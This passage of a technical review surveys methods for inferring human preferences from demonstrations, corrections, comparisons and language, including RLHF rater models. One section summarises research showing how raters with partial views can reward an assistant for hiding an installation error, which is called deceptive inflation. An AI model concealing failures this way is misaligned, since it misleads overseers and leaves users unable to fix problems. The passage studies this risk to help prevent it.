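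A fitted β improved inference even about some people who weren't Boltzmann-rational, namely short-sighted people and people who attend only to the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for a short-sighted person was about the same whatever she wanted, so the learner could estimate it during calibration and reuse it on a new task. For optimists, the best β varied with what they wanted, and when the optimism was very strong, no reward function combined with the Boltzmann formula came close to matching their behaviour.

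The value of β also affects which kind of feedback the learner should ask for. If a person is careful, the learner gets the most information from demonstrations, because she chooses from every possible route. A careless person is likely to choose one of the many routes that reveal little, so comparisons are more useful for her because they limit her to two options that the learner has picked to be informative. When the β levels were 0.1, 10 and 1, a learner that assumed β = 1 throughout did worse, largely because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

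In a follow-up study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery. The learner fitted β on four of the reward functions and inferred the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

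Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β to guess low. They argue partly from a proof that if a person chooses perfectly, her true reward function is always among the best-fitting candidates, whatever β the learner assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the park is a counterexample. When the grass is fine to walk on, a walker who takes the pavement has chosen perfectly, yet "off limits" fits her choice better at any β above zero. The paper's simulations and the losses in the table still support the advice, but a low guess can lead the learner to pass over the kind of feedback that people are good at giving.

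Calibration relies on the assumption that people can pursue an assigned reward function as they would their own, a difficulty that Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge.

### When no candidate explains a correction

Using a single β for each kind of feedback treats all demonstrations alike and all corrections alike. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate β separately for each correction, and they treat a low estimate as a sign that none of the robot's candidate reward functions explains what the person did.

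Their example is a robot arm that carries a cup past someone. She pushes it away because it is too close to her. The robot has no concept of distance from people, but her push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot concludes that she wants the cup nearer the table. To avoid this, the robot works out the easiest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount, and compares it with the push she gave:

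β = k / (2 × (effort of her push − effort of the easiest push))

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If her push took 10 units of effort and the easiest push would have taken 9, β is 3.5, and she probably meant to lower the arm. If the easiest push would have taken 1 unit, β is 0.39. She pushed mostly sideways, so she was probably correcting something else. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction was relevant, using examples of pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It makes the full update if that probability is 1 and keeps its previous beliefs if it is 0.

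Twelve people supplied those examples by correcting the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The estimated β was close to zero when the robot's model didn't include the feature they were correcting, and significantly higher when it did.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 participants correct the arm while it was learning, using either the new method or one that learned fully from every push. The two methods did equally well when people corrected something the robot's model included. When they corrected something the model left out, the arm's path was significantly closer to the desired one with the new method (p = 0.001). Participants also noticed less unintended learning. They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted, which may be because ignoring a push only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing.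 If its model left out the cup's angle, for example, the robot still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright.

According to *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), the method's greatest weakness is that a wrong set of candidates can still contain one that happens to explain what the person did. This is more likely the richer the set is. For example, the walker who keeps to the pavement out of habit never does anything that would lower the robot's confidence. Bobu expects more varied observations to make such coincidences rarer, but leaves open how many a robot would need.

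### Assuming only that she improves

Another way to hedge is to make a weaker assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes a condition on how well the person does over time, rather than a formula for each choice. Suppose a walker is still finding out which route she likes best, and each route is worth between 0 and 1 to her. Her regret is the total reward she misses over T walks by not always taking the best route. The paper assumes that her regret is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T, so the average she misses per walk shrinks to zero. Such a person is called a no-regret learner.

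The robot's method is simple: it assumes that whatever she did last time is best. It therefore repeats her mistakes one walk later, and has nobody to copy on its first turn. Its own total shortfall is at most

1 + f(T)

If f(T) is the square root of T, the robot misses at most 1 + 10 = 11 points over 100 walks, or 0.11 per walk. Over 10,000 walks, it misses at most 1 + 100 = 101 points, or about 0.01 per walk. When the person faces different situations, the robot copies what she last did in each, and the number of situations replaces the 1 in these sums.

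The guarantee holds whether the walker is literal or teaching. She can take detours to teach the robot, as long as the reward she gives up stays within f(T). But the assumption rules out people who never improve. If the procrastinator delays every paper by eight days, the reward she loses grows in proportion to the number of papers, and the guarantee becomes meaningless.

Assuming so little means the robot learns only what her best action is. If she always takes the pavement, she may like it far more than the other routes or like them all equally. Both are consistent with no regret, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee that the error in the inferred rewards shrinks. If workmen close the pavement, the robot has learned nothing about where to walk instead. Since it only copies her, it also can't do better than she does.

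A stronger assumption allows the robot to recover more. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational given her current estimate of each route's value, and her estimates approach the truth. The robot can then count how often she takes each route and run the formula backwards:

difference in value = (1/β) × ln(share of one route / share of the other)

If she takes the pavement on 73 walks in 100 and the grass on 27, and β is 1, the pavement is worth about 1 point more. The paper proves that the average error in these values shrinks as the robot watches for longer, although the bound is loose if she takes some routes very rarely. However, the robot has to know β to work out the full set of rewards, which is the kind of assumption this approach was meant to avoid.

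### Acting cautiously

Even if a robot can't improve its beliefs, it can still choose actions that would do little harm if those beliefs were wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies this idea to reward functions that a designer has written by hand. Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never imagines that it will meet lava, so her reward function has no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through it.

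Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one, much as IRL treats a demonstration. The behaviour model is

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

The last term measures how well a robot would, on average, achieve what Alice really wants if it followed her written reward function in the environment she designed it for. That environment had no lava, so her written function is equally likely whether her true reward function penalises lava or ignores it. The robot can therefore learn a lot from the written function about how she values dirt and grass, but nothing about how she values lava.

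An uncertain robot may still drive through the lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to crossing being worth −10, 0 or 10 points, and expects to lose 1 point by going round. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes average value drives through. A risk-averse robot compares the worst cases, −10 for crossing and −1 for the detour, and goes round.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several methods of risk-averse planning. The robot can take the worst case separately for each state or once for the whole trajectory, or it can compare each state with a familiar baseline. The choice can change what the robot does. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar surfaces, and every candidate reward function gives −10 to one surface and 0 to the other, but the candidates disagree about which is which. Taking the worst case for each surface gives a total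 of −20, while taking it for the whole route gives −10. If the detour scores −15, the robot takes it under the first method but not the second.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design with risk-averse planning in small simulated worlds. In one kind of test, two sensors had always given the same location for the target during training, and Alice's reward function happened to rely on only one of them. The robot then met squares that registered as the target on that sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the reward function literally went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that registered on both sensors. They report that their approach did substantially better overall than literal interpretation.

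Inverse reward design has been described as a pragmatic interpretation of a reward function, with Alice, who wrote the function, as the speaker. The robot therefore needs an accurate model of which environments she had in mind and how good she is at writing reward functions. If it assumes she never considered some surface, when in fact she deliberately left it without a penalty, it will wrongly discard her decision.

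The main objection to caution is that it gives up useful actions. In the earlier delivery example, the short cut across the lawn gains 0.6 points and trespassing loses 1, so on average the short cut is worth taking whenever the probability of "off limits" is below 60 per cent. A robot that plans for the worst case won't take it even at 1 per cent, and so gives up an average of 0.59 points per delivery. In an unfamiliar place, where almost everything could be bad under some candidate interpretation, such a robot may do very little.

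### Asking, and interpreting the answer

A robot can also ask, but it has a reason to only if it is still unsure. After one crossing on the pavement, the mixture robot gives "off limits" a probability of 5/6, so it makes its delivery by the pavement and gains nothing extra. If it could ask and get a reliable answer, it would have a one in six chance of learning that the grass is fine and gaining 0.6 points, so the question is worth 0.1 points on average. The pragmatic robot is certain after the same crossing, so it expects to gain nothing by asking, even when it has misread a literal walker.

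In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot decides what to ask about by looking at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who always keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it past a laptop at very different distances may not care how close it gets to the laptop, or may not have managed to attend to both at once. The robot compares this variation with what it would expect from people who were attending to the feature and from people who weren't. It then tells the person that it is unsure about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

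Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. True reward, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst paths, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The gain depended on the learner treating the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. When it gave all features and demonstrations equal weight, reward fell by 0.017. People told to think about the laptop seem to have paid less attention to the rest of the task, and a learner that didn't allow for this drew the wrong conclusions from their demonstrations.

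Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, object that asking for more demonstrations burdens someone who has already struggled to give them. Their robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then picks the question it expects to learn the most from. In simulations, this raised the reward by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions, compared with a standard method that trusted the original demonstrations throughout. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one task.

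In a study with 12 people, both the revised beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the inferred reward after ten questions. Each made the other more effective. The explanations also reduced people's reported workload. But the researchers specified which feature was unclear, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify it.

The explanations had a drawback in the simulations. When only one feature was unclear, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated people compared the paths on that feature alone, so their answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One real participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to weigh everything together. If someone who weighs everything together rejects a path because it would spill the coffee, a robot that interprets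 her answer as being only about the laptop may infer that she likes the cup to pass close to it.

An answer is therefore more behaviour for the robot to interpret, and misinterpreting it quickly reduces its value. In the park, "keep to the pavement" might mean that the grass is always off limits or only that it is muddy today. If the robot misunderstands one answer in five, in either direction, the value of its question falls from 0.1 points to about 0.013. If the question takes up walker's time worth more than 0.013 points, the pair would be better off if the robot stayed on the pavement without asking.

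## Comparisons and instructions given to language models

When a person answers a robot's question, the robot has to guess whether they weighed everything or only the feature it asked about. Developers of language models face this problem on a far larger scale, because they train their models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Raters then compare pairs of answers. In one example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The rater prefers the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source.

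The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They often build it by removing a language model's final layer and adding one that outputs a single number. The training relies on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If they are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores 1 point higher, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, 90 per cent. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

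The formula is a literal behaviour model, since it assumes that the rater isn't trying to teach the language model anything, though real raters sometimes are. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues which found that people often adjust their judgements when they believe a system will learn from them. Some override their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

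Suppose a rater thinks politeness makes an answer 1 point better. If she were only reporting her preference, she would pick the polite answer 73 per cent of the time. Instead, she picks it 90 per cent of the time to emphasise politeness, and the reward model learns a gap of 2.2 points. If she exaggerated all her preferences in the same proportion, the reward model would still rank answers in the same order, as it does with a wrong β. But she may exaggerate only the preferences she thinks the model needs to learn. Suppose she values accuracy at 1.5 points and reports this faithfully, picking the accurate answer 82 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores a polite wrong answer 0.7 points above a blunt correct one, although she would score the correct one 0.5 points higher.

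Exaggerating the gap between two answers' scores affects training even when their ranking stays the same. In the last stage, developers train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. The penalty is partly meant to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. If the penalty has strength τ (tau), the best policy multiplies the fine-tuned model's odds of giving answer A instead of B by exp(gap/τ), where the gap is A's score minus B's. With τ = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a gap of 2.2 multiplies them by 81, so exaggerating the gap has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

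A pragmatic reward model could allow for this by dividing every gap by 2.2. It would then recover the right value from the rater who was making a point, but it would value a literal rater's 1-point preference at only 0.45. As in the park, the correction helps only if the learner knows which kind of person is giving the feedback.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Even a rater with no wish to teach may be comparing something other than what the learner assumes. When she compares two clips of a machine at work, the usual assumption is that she adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that she judges the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, which here means the reward that a clip's decisions threw away. If chance plays no part in what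 happens,

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

For example, suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, five steps away. In the first clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the second it drives two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so a rater who adds up rewards has no preference. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so a rater who judges by regret picks the first 98 per cent of the time. A rater who adds up rewards can even prefer a car that is about to hit a wall over one that escapes with a scrape, because the crash comes after the clip has ended.

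Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people. The participants first learned a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and then compared short clips of it. The regret model predicted their choices slightly better than the summed-reward model. Based on the reported losses, it assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 57 per cent to the choices people made, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for guessing.

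The difference mattered more for learning. With few choices to learn from, the regret-based learner found a near-optimal way to play more often than the summed-reward learner. With many choices, both succeeded, but Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips solely to help the summed-reward learner, and without those clips it did worse than moving at random.

One reason is that summed reward is ambiguous. If every step earned the van 1 point instead of losing it 1, the difference in summed reward between any two clips of equal length would stay the same, so people choosing by summed reward would make the same choices. But the van's best plan would then be never to arrive. Regret distinguishes the two cases because the change alters which decisions are good. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices by people who follow the regret model are enough to identify the optimal policies.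 They acknowledge that the model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when people know little about the task.

Raters of language models usually compare two complete answers to one prompt. If nothing comes afterwards, the immediate-reward and regret models of the rater predict the same choice, but their predictions can differ when the conversation continues. Suppose someone wants help planning a trip. The assistant could guess where she would like to go, which is worth 2 points now and 1 point later, or ask about her budget, which is worth nothing now but 5 points later. A rater who judges only the immediate reward picks the guess 88 per cent of the time, while one who judges by regret picks the question 88 per cent of the time, because its total is 2 points higher.

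If the learner takes the second rater's choices as reports of immediate reward, it concludes that asking is in itself worth 2 points more than guessing. This error is harmless as long as the traveller can reply. But if she is about to board a plane and has time to read only one message, the error leads the model to ask about her budget when a guess would have been more useful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this kind of error.

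Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that summed reward remains the most common assumption. They say the main method of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption, so the choice between them has mattered little in practice. They expect it to matter more as developers train models for longer tasks.

Later research has also questioned regret itself. The "best total from the end" assumes that the machine will act perfectly after the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with the rater's belief about what the machine will do. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. Suppose the cliff road gains 1 point if the car makes the right decision at the next bend and loses 1 if it doesn't, while the inland road is worth 0. A rater who expects perfect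 driving picks the cliff road 73 per cent of the time. If the trained car will get the bend right only two times in five, the cliff road is worth −0.2, and a rater who knows this picks it 45 per cent of the time.

In a study with people, Dandekar and colleagues found that raters' beliefs about the machine's abilities significantly changed their choices, and that a simple intervention could shift those beliefs. In simulations, training usually worked best when raters had roughly accurate beliefs, and assuming the machine was perfect often made the result worse. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal rater as the one whose labels produce the best trained machine. This rater is much like a teacher, because the best label depends on how the machine will learn from it. They treat this ideal as a theoretical reference point, because identifying the best labels could require knowing in advance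 how the training will turn out.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

When a language model installs software or searches the web, people don't see much of what it does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when raters judge such work from an incomplete record. In their example, an assistant tries and fails to install graphics software. It can leave the error message in the log or redirect the message so that the user never sees it.

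An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible rater can reward concealment. Suppose leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user can't fix what she doesn't know about. When the rater sees a log with no error, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure. The clean log is therefore worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 on average. That is 3.8 points better than the visible error, so she prefers the clean log 98 per cent of the time. The reward model learns that hiding an error is 3.8 points better than showing it, when it is actually 1 point worse. The rater would prefer the log with the visible error only if she thought the chance of concealment was above five in six.

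Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which the events fully determine what the rater sees. It follows from splitting up the average reward that a policy appears to earn:

apparent reward = true reward + overestimates − underestimates

With unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy with the highest apparent reward. If that policy is actually worse than the best one, raters must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, and hiding the error is an example. They call the second overjustification, which means accepting a lower true reward to make a good impression. An assistant does this if it fills the log with needless detail to reassure a rater who would otherwise doubt good work.

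The learner could instead treat each choice as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened, but this may not be enough even if it knows her beliefs exactly. From the comparison of the two logs, it can infer only that the clean one is worth −1.2 on average, relative to −5 for the visible error. An untouched computer could be worth 0 and a hidden failure −6, or they could be worth −1.5 and 0. If she always believes that a clean log has an 80% chance of meaning an untouched computer and a 20% chance of meaning a hidden failure, repeating the comparison will never distinguish these two possibilities. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity vanishes in some tasks but is large enough in others to allow very bad policies.

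*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of interpreting feedback as a judgement of the behaviour that the rater believes she saw. *RLHS* (2025) tries to make raters' beliefs more accurate by having them judge outcomes they have already experienced instead of ones they have to predict. A user who has tried to open the software knows that the installation failed, whatever the log contains. This approach requires a weaker assumption about the user than modelling her beliefs does, but some consequences take years to appear.

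### Preferences in an instruction

Developers train a language model on comparisons before anyone uses it. After that, people direct it mainly with instructions, which can also reveal more than the action they request. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied this in flight booking. An assistant that hears "I'd like the JetBlue flight" can simply book it, but the words may also show a general preference for JetBlue, which would help with the next trip. The paper's model infers preferences by modelling why a speaker would choose those words. In experiments, it did this more accurately than a system that first turned the words into an action and then applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to the action.

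In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues distinguished instructions (telling a machine what to do) from descriptions (telling it what is good). They found that instructions work better when the machine has little autonomy, and descriptions work better when it will have to act on its own. For example, "Book the JetBlue flight" settles today's booking, while "I like JetBlue" can also help the machine choose flights next month.

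The feature a speaker chooses to mention is evidence of what she cares about, because she could have mentioned another. Suppose a traveler can fly JetBlue at 8 a.m. or another airline at noon, and she is equally likely to care about the airline or about flying in the morning. She would book JetBlue in either case, so the booking alone doesn't show which she cares about. But suppose she asks for "the JetBlue flight" when she could have asked for "the morning flight". If people who care about the airline name it nine times in ten, and people who care about the time name the airline three times in ten, her words raise the probability that she cares about the airline from 1/2 to 3/4. If the airlines swap departure times next week, the assistant can book JetBlue at noon and will usually be right.

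Suppose instead that the booking site lists flights only by airline, so everyone names the airline. Her words then carry no information about her preference, so the probability should stay at 1/2. An assistant that still assumes she chose them to be informative puts it at 3/4 and books a noon flight, though she may have wanted to arrive early. The experiment with pragmatic and literal speakers showed that language models can be slow to abandon this kind of assumption.

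Omissions are harder to interpret. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, give the example of a person who asks a robot to prepare an apple without saying whether to wash it, cut it or put it on a plate. People leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. If she doesn't mention washing, she may not mind either way, may think it too obvious to mention, or may not have thought of it. The robot should respond differently in each case.

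### Filling in what the words leave out

Past behaviour can help to fill the gap. Xu and colleagues built a test with 290 household preferences, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge or cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. A model sees three demonstrations by the same user, without any explanation, and then plans how to carry out a vague instruction in a new room. The error is the number of actions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn its plan into the reference plan. These are the results for GPT-5.5, which received the demonstrations as text:

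| | Plans directly from the demonstrations | States the preference first, then plans | Receives the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and how to put things | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| The order of tasks | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

All the language models that Xu and colleagues checked followed the literal instruction more than 95 per cent of the time, so testing only for that would have missed these errors. Stating the preference in words before planning reduced the error considerably. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring the preference. The first row supports this, but in the second row most of the error remains even after the model receives the correct preference. Some of that remaining error may not be real failure, because a plan can respect a preference and still differ from the single reference plan.

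Other systems use words to explain an action that happens at the same time. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone and, in doing so, away from a puddle as well. The steering doesn't show which one she minded. If she also says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model marks the cone as relevant, estimates how much its importance should change, and gives its confidence in that estimate. Their assumptions lead to this change in the weight the car gives to keeping its distance from each object:

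change = (Δ + μ/v_words) / (1/v_prior + 1/v_words)

Here Δ is how much the correction increased the distance, and μ is the change that the language model infers from her words. v_words is the uncertainty of that inference, and v_prior sets how freely the weight can move.

Suppose she steers 1 unit further from both objects. If she says nothing and v_prior = 1, both weights rise by 1. If she names the cones, the language model might give the cone μ = 3 and v_words = 0.25, so its weight rises by 2.6. The puddle's v_prior might drop to 0.01, so its weight hardly changes. If she only shouts "Stay away!", both objects remain relevant. With μ = 2 and v_words = 4, both weights rise by 1.2, so a vague remark adds little to what the car learns from the steering.

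In simulated driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced the error in the inferred reward by more than 70 per cent compared with using corrections alone or combining them with words by simpler rules. Participants in user studies also preferred the behaviour it learned. The method interprets words pragmatically, assuming that the driver picks words that would change the car's current weights to match hers. She therefore has to infer the car's current weights from its driving, and teachers can get this wrong.

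Raters can also explain their comparisons in words. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot that must fetch a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can predict every choice from colour alone and later pick a small red box over a large blue one. If the rater adds "because it picks up the large box", the learner can split each score into a part that matches her reason and a part that doesn't, and train the matching part to explain her choice. This made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate when the colours changed.

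The strictest version of the method also trains the learner to score both options equally on everything outside the stated reason. This assumes that nothing else affected her choice. If she also liked how the robot avoided scratching the table, but thought this too obvious to mention, the learner will wrongly attribute that part of her choice to the reason she stated. Hwang and colleagues offer a looser version for such cases, which only encourages the learner to make the stated reason count for more than everything else.

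### Testing how language models read hints

These systems depend on language models understanding what people mean. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested this with a party game. One player sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a short clue. The other player uses the clue to guess the number. One person's clue for 70 was "early winter", and the average human guess was 76.3. The test had 100 such problems, with 40 human guesses for each.

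The best models guessed about as accurately as people, and their average guesses correlated with human ones at more than 0.9. But people's guesses varied more. A model can match the average human guess and still be too sure of its interpretation, which would lead it to draw conclusions that are too strong when learning from feedback.

The researchers also added an explicit layer of pragmatic reasoning, in which the listener considers what other clues the speaker could have given. This made the models better at giving clues but didn't significantly improve their guesses. In one problem, the layer helped by making a model less confident in a wrong number. In another, it hurt by moving a model away from a correct, extreme number, probably because the other clues the model had imagined also pointed to extreme numbers. The result of pragmatic reasoning therefore depends on the alternatives the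 listener thinks of, and in ordinary language nobody can list them all.

The models in this study, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so newer ones may do better. The game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Both players know that the clue is a hint, whereas an assistant has to work out whether an instruction contains one.

### Training raters to fit the formula

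All these methods try to make the learner's model fit people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead changed how people give feedback so that it would fit the model. In the delivery game, they taught participants how many points everything was worth and tried to move their choices towards either summed reward or regret. Some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen, and others learned to calculate it themselves. A third approach changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

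| What changed | People in each group | Significant move towards summed reward | Significant move towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned in one game and made choices in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| The wording of the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

Designers can show people the figure only if they already know the reward function, so this tests the principle but isn't a practical method. The training is more practical, but calculating regret is tiring, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this is why the training didn't carry over to a new game. There was also less room for improvement. Even without training, people's choices in the new game fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted summed reward.

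The effect of a question is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped the question would make people consider where each path ended up, including any good or bad luck on the way, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret, which ignores luck.

In most of the experiments, the changes also led to better learned rewards. In the exception, people who learned to calculate summed reward followed that model much more closely, but the learner did poorly with their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that summed reward leaves about which policies are best. A behaviour model can therefore predict people more accurately, because the people have changed, and still be a poor basis for inferring what they want.

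A more serious objection is that such training may change the preferences people express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how a person turns her reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. Their experiments can't show whether they succeed, because the researchers assigned the points that participants were pursuing. Someone who rates answers about grief or politics has no assigned points and may form her opinion while she answers. Dandekar and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people do this.

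Training the rater can do harm even if it doesn't change what she wants. Suppose the rater who preferred the question about the traveller's budget now has to say which answer has the better immediate outcome. She picks the guess 88 per cent of the time, the rate the summed-reward model predicts. A language model that learns from her choices will guess, and the traveller will be 2 points worse off than if nobody had trained the rater.

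Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could ask people about both outcomes and decisions and keep the answers separate. Answers about outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. The learner needs to know which question each person was answering, and the designer can record this, unlike a person's private reasons for a choice.
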